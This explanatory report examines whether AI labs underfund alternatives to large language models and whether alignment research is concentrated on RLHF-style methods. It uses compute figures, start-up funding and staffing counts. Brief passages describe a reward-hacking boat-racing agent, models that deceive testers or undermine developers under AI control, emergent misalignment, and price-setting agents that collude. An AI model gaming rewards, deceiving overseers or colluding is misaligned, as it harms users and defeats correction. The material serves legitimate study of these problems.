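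### OpenAI's computing credits

Ten current and former employees told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. People familiar with the matter said that the teams behind the video model Sora and the image model DALL-E felt neglected. One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year.

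Jerry Tworek is the best example of someone who left to pursue a different approach. A vice-president of research who had led OpenAI's work on reasoning, he left in January 2026 after seven years, saying publicly that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". He was interested in continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it already knows. Most current models stop learning when their training ends.

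Anonymous sources close to Tworek said that OpenAI's leaders refused his requests for more staff and computing power, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Other anonymous sources said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture more promising. If so, OpenAI may have had scientific as well as commercial grounds for refusing him. But Tworek had no other funder to ask inside the company, so he had to leave to have his approach judged by someone else.

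The same report links two other departures to the change in strategy, though neither person was trying to build a different kind of AI. Andrea Vallone worked on protecting users who became emotionally attached to ChatGPT, which two people said had become impossible. The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that his team was moving from impartial research to work that promoted the company.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the employees' account on the record. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, and that researchers had started hundreds of projects that went beyond any single product.

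Chen and the employees could both be right if much of this foundational research is about language models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final training runs of released models accounted for only 9.6% of that $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. A lab can therefore spend most of its computing budget on research while devoting nearly all of that research to its next language model.

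Figures for 2025 make this interpretation more likely. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that put OpenAI's total spending on cloud computing at $16 billion. To take up more than half of that total, long-term research would have to account for more than $8 billion of the $9 billion. That seems plausible only if Chen counts a lot of work on future language models as long-term research. The figures don't prove him wrong, because they are rough and he was speaking in early 2026 about computing power and investment together.

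### Meta's turn to frontier models

Yann LeCun's departure from Meta in 2025 also resembles the last step of the process, since he reportedly couldn't pursue world models properly at a company focused on language models. Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority that year. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages and promised the new Meta Superintelligence Labs "industry-leading levels of compute".

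The computing power for Meta's flagship models didn't necessarily come from exploratory research. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that in mid-2025 Meta used about half of its AI computing power for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Meta could have diverted some of that power, and it also signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The estimates don't separate FAIR, Meta's fundamental research group, from the company's other AI work, so they can't show whether FAIR lost computing power.

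Meta also kept working on models of the physical world. In 2025 it hired Tim Brooks, who had led DeepMind's effort to build them, according to Transformer. His new job was to build generative models, which produce the images or video themselves. LeCun, who has left Meta, is the best-known supporter of a different approach, in which models predict a compressed description of what will happen and leave out unnecessary detail.

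### The companies' case

Merging two labs can save money by avoiding duplicate work. Before the merger, both of Google's labs were trying to catch up with OpenAI. Two teams training similar language models need many of the same experiments, which a merged team can run just once.

The largest training runs also need pooled computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months, probably from May 2024. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 such chips at the end of 2023 and about 400,000 a year later. If it had about 200,000 in mid-2024, the run used between a fifth and a half of them. OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 if it had split its chips equally among ten research groups.

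Google can also point to Gemini 3 as a result of its merger, but the merged lab then fell behind. By August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and three DeepMind engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritise coding. One of them said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Two separate labs might not both have made this mistake at the same time. A merger puts more people and chips behind each decision, which increases both the benefit of good decisions and the harm from bad ones.

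The need for pooled computing power doesn't justify refusing small grants. Setting aside 2% of OpenAI's projected 2025 research computing budget would have provided $180 million for approaches its leaders doubted. That is more than the $141 million that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, spent on all its research and development computing in a year, according to Denain and Wu. But MiniMax could learn from the leading labs, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. A team with a truly new approach would have much less to copy, so it would achieve less with the same money.

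### Exploration that continues inside

Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world". Its Genie 3 system turns a written description into a realistic environment in which an AI agent can move around. Agents can stay there for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping, but this is a different line of research from predicting text. It could also help Gemini, because Google can train agents cheaply in simulated worlds, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep funding the work.

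OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer in June 2026 to study new architectures, five months after Tworek left. This is good evidence that OpenAI considers designs other than its existing one. Still, a better architecture could go straight into the next version of ChatGPT, so Shazeer may be exploring new ways to build the flagship rather than an alternative to it. Tworek's work might also have improved ChatGPT eventually, which suggests that the potential to improve the flagship isn't enough to get resources if the chief scientist doubts the method.

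The value of these projects as independent bets depends on who can cancel them. If DeepMind's simulated worlds don't improve Gemini, Kavukcuoglu could move their developers to coding, as Google did with Jumper and Adler. Similarly, if Chen's hundreds of projects all need the same chief scientist's approval, his mistaken doubts could end many of them at once.

### Whether the number of independent bets fell

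At Google, fewer people now make independent decisions about AI research. Dean and Hassabis each ran a lab before 2023, and Kavukcuoglu now oversees the single lab that replaced them. The effect on discovery depends on how much computing power it takes to test an idea. Suppose each director would fund a good but unfashionable idea 30% of the time. The chance that at least one funds it is 51% with two directors deciding separately, compared with 30% with one director. But if a fair test needs more computing power than either separate lab has, only the merged lab can run it, and the chance that it does is still 30%.

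Merging Google Brain and DeepMind was a reasonable way to build a competitive language model, but it probably made Google more likely to overlook ideas that take few resources to test. Google could have pooled its chips for Gemini and still let two directors spend smaller research budgets independently.

Publications can't show how much exploration Google lost. Papers that would once have come from Brain or DeepMind now come from one organisation, so a count of organisations would fall even if researchers' work hadn't changed. Computing budgets would be better evidence, but companies rarely disclose them in enough detail. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI computing power, but that figure includes running its models for users and doesn't separate Gemini from exploratory research.

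OpenAI probably narrowed its research outside language models, since ten people described the change and Tworek's public statement fits their account. How far it narrowed is unknown. Employees with reason to complain may be overrepresented among the ten, because someone whose project received plenty of credits has less reason to talk to a journalist.

Research that leaves a lab can continue elsewhere, sometimes with the former employer's money. Google is a founding investor in Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, and will supply it with cloud computing. But the company's first project is to automate large-scale machine-learning experiments, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*, and OpenAI and Anthropic have similar plans. Dean's departure gave the field another independent employer, though its approach is not yet clearly different from that of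 existing labs.

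## Which alternatives to large language models are pursued, and by whom

An approach is neglected if it gets less effort than its chance of success and possible value would justify. Low funding alone doesn't prove neglect, since some ideas, such as perpetual-motion machines, deserve no money. What extra money would achieve matters more. Suppose a new kind of AI would be worth $500 billion and has a 2% chance of working. If another $1 billion would raise that chance to 2.5%, it would add $2.5 billion of expected value, so the approach is probably neglected. If it would raise the chance only to 2.1%, it would add $500 million, and investors would be right not to spend the $1 billion.

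Nobody has reliable numbers of this kind for the real alternatives to large language models. But former Meta and Google DeepMind researchers have founded companies to pursue three of them, and experiments give some idea of how well each works.

### World models that predict in an abstract space

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, builds world models using the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a design he proposed in 2022. JEPA has an encoder, which turns each video frame into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a predictor, which estimates the next embedding from the current one and a planned action. Training reduces the difference between that estimate and the embedding of the frame that actually follows. The embedding can omit unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, which a model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess.

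This training can fail through "collapse". If the encoder turns every frame into the same numbers, the predictor is always right and the model has learned nothing. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, which LeCun co-wrote, prevent this with a loss in two parts:

L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λR

Here ẑ is the predicted embedding and z is the actual one. R is a penalty that grows when the embeddings don't spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, and λ sets its weight. If the next frame's embedding is (2, 5) and the predictor outputs (2, 4), the first part of the loss is 1. An encoder that always produced (0, 0) would cut this to zero, but R would be large.

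To plan, the model encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many sequences of actions, keeps the sequences that end nearest the goal, and tries variations on them. Supporters claim this makes planning faster and helps a model learn cause and effect. The claim about speed has good support. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that Meta's V-JEPA 2 takes about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a comparable method that generates pixels takes about four minutes.

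V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). After further training on only 62 hours of unlabelled robot video, it could plan how a robot arm should handle objects in new surroundings. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the method.

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained the largest JEPA predictor so far, with 8 billion parameters. Given one picture of the finished task, it grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and put it in the right place in 27%. π0.5, a robot model that follows written instructions, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of attempts, respectively. Neither model is close to reliable, and their results aren't directly comparable because they received their goals in different forms and were trained differently.

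JEPA's main weaknesses are that small prediction errors build up over long tasks and that data is scarce. Zholus and colleagues estimate that RoboJEPA is already close to the lowest error it can reach with its current data and training. The most useful data would be first-person video of ordinary tasks, and Transformer reports that start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

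Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that in June the company still had no product and only about a dozen staff. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, had warned that the project "starts with fundamental research", according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. FAIR at Meta produced RoboJEPA almost a year after LeCun left, so Meta still pursues his approach, even though he reportedly couldn't pursue it adequately there.

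### Reinforcement learning without human data

Labs already use reinforcement learning to improve language models, but those models first learn from human text. David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants a system to learn from its own trial and error instead. The learning signal is the reward. One standard way to use it, temporal difference learning, updates the value V that a system assigns to its current situation once it sees what happens next:

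new V = V + α(r + V′ − V)

Here r is the reward just received, V′ is the value of the next situation, and α sets the size of the change. Suppose a chess program values a position at 0.4, makes a move that earns no immediate reward, and values the new position at 0.6. If α is 0.1, it raises the first value to 0.42. Over many games, the results come to affect the values of even the opening positions, without an expert having to say which moves were good.

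Proponents claim that such a system could go beyond what people know. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a shortcut, and learning from experience to a renewable source, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind system that beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, without training on any human games.

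Unlike chess, most work outside games has no exact rules, no clear winner, and no way for a computer to practise millions of times cheaply. FrenchWeb's *Reinforcement learning vs LLM, INEFFABLE INTELLIGENCE lève 937 millions d'euros* lists three unsolved problems: building rich enough environments, paying for the computation that exploration needs, and keeping training stable at large scale. Learning from experience can also be very slow. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, while a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence.

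Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*. Like AMI Labs, it had no product when it raised the money.

### Neurosymbolic systems

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, founded Unreasonable Labs to build them. He compares a language model to a net whose holes more data can shrink but never fully close. He hopes a symbolic procedure, working on a map of concepts that can grow after training, will reach ideas that a language model alone would miss.

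The neural part of these systems usually learns from examples, while the symbolic part applies rules and checks whether the result obeys them, so there is no single learning signal. This combination can help, for example, in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Three discs take seven moves and four take 15. A network that gets each move right 95% of the time would finish the three-disc puzzle 70% of the time and the four-disc puzzle only 46% of the time. A symbolic planner can work out the whole sequence from the rules once a network has recognised where the discs are.

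Researchers at Tufts University tested a neurosymbolic hybrid on a robot version of the puzzle. Marcus reports in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that it solved the three-block version 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. It also succeeded in 78% of attempts at a four-block version it hadn't seen, which the neural models never completed, and used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus has advocated such hybrids for years, and a puzzle with a few exact rules suits them especially well. Their main weakness is that most real tasks don't come with a complete set of rules.

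Unreasonable Labs' own evidence is weaker. The company says its system designed a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. But Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's reporter and her editor gave it the same problem, and scientists have published papers on such structures for decades. The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026.

Government money also supports this kind of research, so start-up funding alone understates the effort. The US Department of Energy funds a neurosymbolic project on manufacturing, according to Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers*.

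### Other architectures

Logical Intelligence develops energy-based models, which assign a low "energy" to arrangements that satisfy every constraint and then search for the lowest. In Sudoku, a grid with two sevens in one row would have a high energy. The company says its system solves Sudoku faster than leading language models (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board*), but ordinary programs also solve Sudoku quickly. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a purely symbolic program, with no neural networks, that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Case and Danger don't recommend giving up neural networks, and their entry did better when they combined it with one. Other companies build world models that generate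 images, such as Google's Genie 3. The chief executive of Odyssey, another such company, told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

### How the sums compare

The last column of the table shows how long each company's latest funding would last if the company spent $9 billion a year, the amount projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2025.

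| Company | Approach | Money raised | Time it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence | Reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | 45 days |
| AMI Labs | Joint-embedding world models | $1.03 billion | 42 days |
| World Labs | Generative world models | $1 billion | 41 days |
| Odyssey | Generative world models | $310 million | 13 days |
| Unreasonable Labs | Neurosymbolic | $13.5 million | 13 hours |

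Together the five companies raised about $3.5 billion, enough for 20 weeks. They also have to pay salaries from it and make it last for years.

This is a huge gap, but early experiments can be cheap. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and can train on a single graphics chip in a few hours. RoboJEPA's largest training run used roughly a sixth of the computation that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, excluding the earlier training of RoboJEPA's encoder. JEPA has therefore never had a run on the scale of today's language models. If data is the limit, though, a much larger run would waste money until somebody collects more data.

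World models and reinforcement learning do not seem underfunded, since investors will give a billion dollars to a company pursuing them before it has a product. Neurosymbolic research is more plausibly neglected, because it has promising results on narrow tests but little visible private funding. More money might still achieve little if nobody can get the symbolic part to work on problems without clear rules.

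### New companies with familiar founders

These start-ups have their own directors and budgets, so they could restore some of the independent decision-making lost when labs merged research groups. But many of their founders come from the same few labs. Four of the six co-founders Ineffable added in 2026 had worked at DeepMind. AMI Labs' leaders include several people from Meta, and its chief scientist, Saining Xie, has worked at both Meta and DeepMind, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, has since launched another London company, Metis Reasoning (Butcher, 2026, *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations*).

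A shared employer matters less than whether the companies would all fail for the same reason, and several pursue closely related ideas. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton, who taught Silver as a doctoral student, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Jerry Tworek's new company, Core Automation, also focuses on continuous learning. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver and Sutton's joint 2025 paper relied on world models, so Silver's approach is not clearly separate from LeCun's. LeCun also chairs Logical Intelligence's research board, which Marcus, in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, took as a conversion to neurosymbolic AI.

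Suppose five companies each have a 10% chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. Now suppose all five depend on a single idea that has a 20% chance of being right, and if it is right, each company has an independent 50% chance of making it work. Each company's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 19%.

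Researchers with a different background don't necessarily pursue a different method. NeoCognition (2026), which grew out of a research group at Ohio State University, announced $40 million in funding for agents that learn on the job. Its founders are known for their work on agents based on large language models.

The start-ups also depend on some of the companies they hope to overtake. Google and Nvidia both invested in Ineffable, and Nvidia also invested in AMI Labs. This funding helps sustain alternatives, but larger companies can also hire away the people behind them, and a start-up whose founders return to a large lab no longer adds much variety. Verdict reports that Meta hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, after failing to buy the company.

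### How quickly labs could switch

Neglecting alternatives to language models would do little harm if labs could switch to them quickly, as Astral Codex Ten argues they could. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and a new design could now reach the same size almost immediately. According to the post, if language models stopped improving, there would therefore be only "a few months of confusion" before companies resumed scaling with whichever alternative worked.

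RoboJEPA's development suggests that a few months may not be enough to judge whether JEPA scales, even when starting from a four-year-old design. The model improved predictably with one Meta encoder but not with that encoder's immediate predecessor. With the first training method, smaller models often beat larger ones at reaching around an obstacle. Larger models pulled ahead consistently only after the researchers trained them to predict ten steps at a time instead of two and added sharper images. A lab in a hurry could have put far more computing power into the first version and concluded that JEPA doesn't scale.

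In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) make a related argument from research on ulcers. They credit small groups of dissenters with keeping the bacterial theory alive, and argue that it might have disappeared in a more uniform community.

Specialised hardware looks like a smaller obstacle, at least for the best-funded alternatives. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Ineffable chose Nvidia chips on Google's cloud. RoboJEPA and LeWorldModel also run on graphics chips, and their predictors are transformers. A lab could therefore reuse its data centres, although reinforcement learning would also need simulated worlds that nobody has built yet. The hardware lottery remains a problem for methods that don't suit these chips.

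Trained people may be harder to find. Three of Ineffable's new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. He could hire them because DeepMind had funded this kind of research for years. A lab that switched to an approach nobody had funded would have to train its own specialists while its rivals did the same.

Astral Codex Ten's argument is therefore much stronger for alternatives that already have active teams and run on existing chips than for ideas that nobody is developing. Keeping a team of fifty researchers going for a year, at $1 million each, would cost about as much as two days of OpenAI's projected research computing.

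### Why more variety isn't automatically safer

Marblestone argues that one alternative, systems that learn entirely from their own experience, may be harder to align than language models. He told the publication Transformer that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising language models first. In an early OpenAI experiment, reinforcement learning agents in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. If finishing earned 100 points once and circling earned ten points every five seconds, for example, circling for more than 50 seconds would earn more than finishing, and nothing in the reward would show the agent that its designers wanted it to finish.

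If Ineffable builds a system without human data, that system couldn't learn values from human writing. RLHF might also be hard to apply, because it usually starts with a model that can already write answers for people to compare. Symbolic systems could be easier to check, since people can read their rules, but the rules can still leave out something important. An alternative might avoid a weakness that all language models share and still be more dangerous than any of them, so its developers would need to work on alignment before scaling it up.

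## How alignment research came to centre on a few methods

More people now work on RLHF and closely related methods than on any other approach to alignment. This concentration makes sense if these methods will keep working on models that know more than their raters, or if nobody has a better idea. It is dangerous if the methods fail on such models and nobody has done the years of work needed to develop alternatives.

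### How RLHF works

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and a model writes two answers. A rater picks the one she prefers. Raters do this for many thousands of pairs.

A second network, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

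Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 73%. If raters choose A less often than that, training moves the scores closer together.

Finally, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model, because the model might otherwise end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. The value of an answer is then:

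score − β × ln(new probability / old probability)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gave answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80% of the time. With β at 0.5, training settles at about 65% for A and 35% for B. At that point the reward after the penalty is 1.41 for both answers, so moving further would gain nothing. With β at 1, A rises only to 40%, and with β at 0.1 the model gives A almost every time.

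This procedure can turn a slight bias among raters into a consistent fault. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one 60% of the time, and the original model gives each answer half the time. With β at 0.1, the trained model gives the wrong answer 98% of the time. Developers can catch this only on questions that someone at the company can answer.

### What the later methods change

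Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, mainly replaces human comparisons with a language model's. People write a list of principles, and the model picks the answer that fits them better. In an earlier stage, the model also criticises and rewrites its own answers. Using a model makes comparisons much cheaper, and people can read the principles behind them, but the model may misapply a principle.

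Direct preference optimisation, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. In the wine example, the natural logarithm of A's probability rose by 1.18 and that of B's fell by 0.82. These changes differ by 2, and multiplying that by β (0.5) gives 1, the difference between the two scores. A developer can therefore skip the scores and adjust the language model directly until its probabilities imply that raters prefer A 73% of the time. This saves a lot of computation, but the result still depends on the raters' comparisons.

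Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and rewards it for reasoning through the relevant ones before it answers. A second model, which is given the rules, scores the answers.

All four methods need a human or AI judge that can recognise a good answer, so they are much less independent of each other than they seem. If no available judge can tell a good answer from one that only looks good, all four have the same problem.

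### From one paper to several labs

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the paper that made RLHF practical for deep learning. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like what they wanted. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, although it would be hard to write a formula for a good backflip.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) had six authors, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI, and Jan Leike and Shane Legg at DeepMind. Amodei and Tom Brown, another of the six, helped found Anthropic in 2021. Leike moved to OpenAI that year and to Anthropic in 2024, while Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, stayed there. John Schulman, the lead author of the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF, also worked at Anthropic before joining Thinking Machines.

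All three labs therefore employed someone who had helped develop the method, so their use of it doesn't count as three independent judgements. But RLHF would probably have spread without these moves, because the evidence for it was public and any company could see its value. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

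Christiano, one of the method's main inventors, later founded the Alignment Research Center and helped start one of the field's smaller agendas there. The center's theorists look for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do.

### Where the effort goes

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the consultancy Arb Research, gives the broadest recent staffing estimates, covering about 70 agendas in the year to November 2025. It uses "iterative alignment" for improving existing models by adjusting their outputs, which includes RLHF and its descendants. The table gives its estimates for some agendas in full-time equivalents, so two people working half-time count as one.

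| Agenda | Aim | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust existing models through their outputs | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out what a network's parts compute | 100–200 |
| Safeguards | Put filters and monitors around a model | At least 100 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | Prove that a system's outputs meet a safety rule | 10–100 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Test and audit groups of AI systems | 10–15 |
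| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Predict how AI systems will treat each other | 10 |
| Scientist AI | Build a system that predicts but has no goals | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Learn from the brain circuits behind social instincts | 1–5 |
| Agent foundations | Define agency and goals mathematically | No estimate |

These figures are rough. The reviewers weren't specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each. They also qualified the figure of 500 with "in some sense". It covers most labs' post-training teams, and many of those people spend much of their time making models more useful or pleasant, so it probably overstates how many work on safety.

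The gap is still large. The review's 17 estimates for agendas in theory, multi-agent safety, and systems that are safe by design add up to between 66 and 253 people, so even the highest total is about half the figure for iterative alignment. But the 14 agendas that study models' internal workings add up to between 384 and 934 people. Some people probably appear under several headings, which would make these totals too high. Even so, alignment research seems to have at least two large centres, both studying the kind of model that labs already build.

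An older count of papers shows a similar pattern. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, placing each in the single category that fitted it best.

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a network's internal workings) | 19 |
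| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a fault for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

The four largest categories contained 86% of the papers. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, so this category partly reflects one company's interests. Companies may do more robustness research than they publish, since publishing a defence can help attackers get around it.

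*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research (2025)* gives a newer count, covering January 2020 to March 2025 and using broader categories. It found 255 safety and reliability papers from companies (20% of their papers on generative AI) and 438 from universities (14% of theirs). The companies' safety work was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. Work on the safety of AI agents was "notably absent", although companies were already building many of them. The two counts overlap in time and use different categories, so they can't show whether the concentration grew.

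### Why companies chose these topics

Delaney and colleagues considered how each kind of research could help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its models more useful. RLHF does well on all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to give illegal advice and much more helpful. Research on power-seeking does badly, since a model that avoids acquiring resources or pursuing goals persistently may be less useful as an agent.

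The same incentives apply within the largest category. In debate, for example, two copies of a model criticise each other's arguments and a person decides which is right. This could help people judge answers they couldn't have written, but it needs more research before companies can use it. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods like RLHF, which benefit them sooner.

They also named three categories with few or no papers: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They thought companies would probably have little more reason to pursue these in future. The prediction about model organisms now looks too pessimistic. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in many other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. Both OpenAI and Anthropic published work on it, and Arb Research estimates that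 between 10 and 50 people now study it.

This suggests that labs can take up a neglected topic quickly when a cheap experiment gives a striking result, but may be much slower to do so without one. Since the count, all three companies have also taken up AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work from a model that may be trying to undermine its developers.

### What the main methods take for granted

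Arb Research lists the assumptions under which iterative alignment would be enough. Several are about timing: that language models aren't yet very dangerous, that progress will be fairly smooth, and that models will become easy to align before they become capable of serious harm. If these hold, developers will see each fault while it is still small enough to fix.

Other assumptions about what happens inside a model are that it learns concepts similar to ours, that training doesn't create an internal process with goals of its own, and that its first attempts to deceive testers will be clumsy enough to notice. A stronger version assumes that people can see much of how a model thinks. That would also help with chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

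The remaining assumptions, all about training, are that people's preferences come through despite errors in the data, that a fairly shallow change to a model is enough to align it, and that rewarding good behaviour also removes bad behaviour that nobody tested for. The last assumption matters a great deal because a developer can reward a model for refusing 10,000 dangerous requests but can only hope that it also refuses the next one, which may look quite different.

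The list is Arb Research's reconstruction, and labs may not accept all of it. Some people who use these methods clearly don't think they will be enough. The review's list of critics includes Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who has said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A researcher can improve RLHF because it helps now and still expect it to fail later. Counts of staff and papers are therefore a better measure of what people work on than of what they believe.

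### Agendas that start elsewhere

Researchers in agent foundations try to define agency, goals and optimisation mathematically, in a way that would apply to any kind of AI. They reject the idea that correcting a powerful system's outputs until they look right is enough to align it. For example, if an AI rewrites its own code, using RLHF to reward the current version for behaving well does not prove that the rewritten version will have the same goals. Researchers on a closely related agenda look for conditions under which it would. Arb Research names eight people working on agent foundations.

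Guaranteed-safe AI relies on proof rather than on trust in the AI's training. People write a safety rule and a mathematical model of the world, and the AI has to prove that its proposed action obeys the rule in that model. A heating controller might have to prove that a boiler never goes above 80°C. A separate program can check the proof, so it doesn't matter how the AI was trained or whether it is honest. But if the model of the boiler leaves out a valve that sometimes sticks, the boiler can overheat even though the proof is correct. Writing an adequate model is much harder for a hospital or an economy than for a boiler.

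Scientist AI, a proposal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is based on the idea that a powerful system may not need goals. The system would estimate how likely various explanations and outcomes are, without trying to bring any outcome about. It could also check an ordinary AI agent's actions and block, for instance, any that it estimated had more than a 1% chance of causing serious harm. But companies earn a lot from agents that complete tasks by themselves, so they have less reason to build a system that only predicts.

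Researchers in multi-agent safety drop the assumption that aligning each model separately is enough. Suppose two shops each use an AI agent to set prices, and each agent faithfully tries to raise its owner's profit. The agents may learn to keep prices high together, which harms customers and could be illegal. Raters who saw only one agent's decisions at a time might approve every decision. These researchers use game theory to predict such behaviour and build simulations to test for it.

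Brain-like AGI safety would matter most if a company like Ineffable Intelligence succeeded in building AI that learns from its own experience. Steven Byrnes, who works on this agenda, studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts, hoping that such an AI could have similar ones. At most five people work on the agenda, according to Arb Research. If AI moved away from language models, much of what the larger agendas have learned might not carry over, and very few people would have prepared for the change.

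### The case for concentrating

The main methods work on models that people already use. A lab can train a model with a new kind of feedback, test it within weeks, and release the improvement to hundreds of millions of users. RLHF has made models much more helpful and less likely to insult people or assist with crimes, whereas agent-foundations theorems have no comparable benefit today.

Quick feedback also helps researchers abandon ideas that don't work. Many interpretability researchers had high hopes for sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features that people can try to name. In 2025 a DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on practical tasks, and the team made them a lower priority. Somebody with a mistaken theory of superintelligent agents could work on it for a decade without getting such a clear result.

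Some neglected agendas have also produced little for the work put into them. Arb Research lists five outputs in a year from guaranteed-safe AI, including a workshop report. It lists two for Scientist AI, one of which is on a different subject, the pitfalls of systems that automate research. If an agenda has made little progress because its central problem is too hard, more money may not help.

It is hard to argue that multi-agent safety is small because its researchers achieve nothing. The review lists 24 outputs for the field's two main agendas, which have 20 to 25 people, and 43 for iterative alignment, which has over 500. These counts don't show that multi-agent researchers are more productive, because the lists are incomplete and lab staff often don't publish.

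The success of RLHF is also mostly evidence about answers that people can judge. It is little evidence of whether the method will work when they can't, which is the case that worries many of its critics. Fast feedback is an advantage, but it attracts researchers to problems that already show up in today's models. If some dangers appear only in more capable systems, researchers who always choose problems with the quickest feedback will start working on those dangers late.

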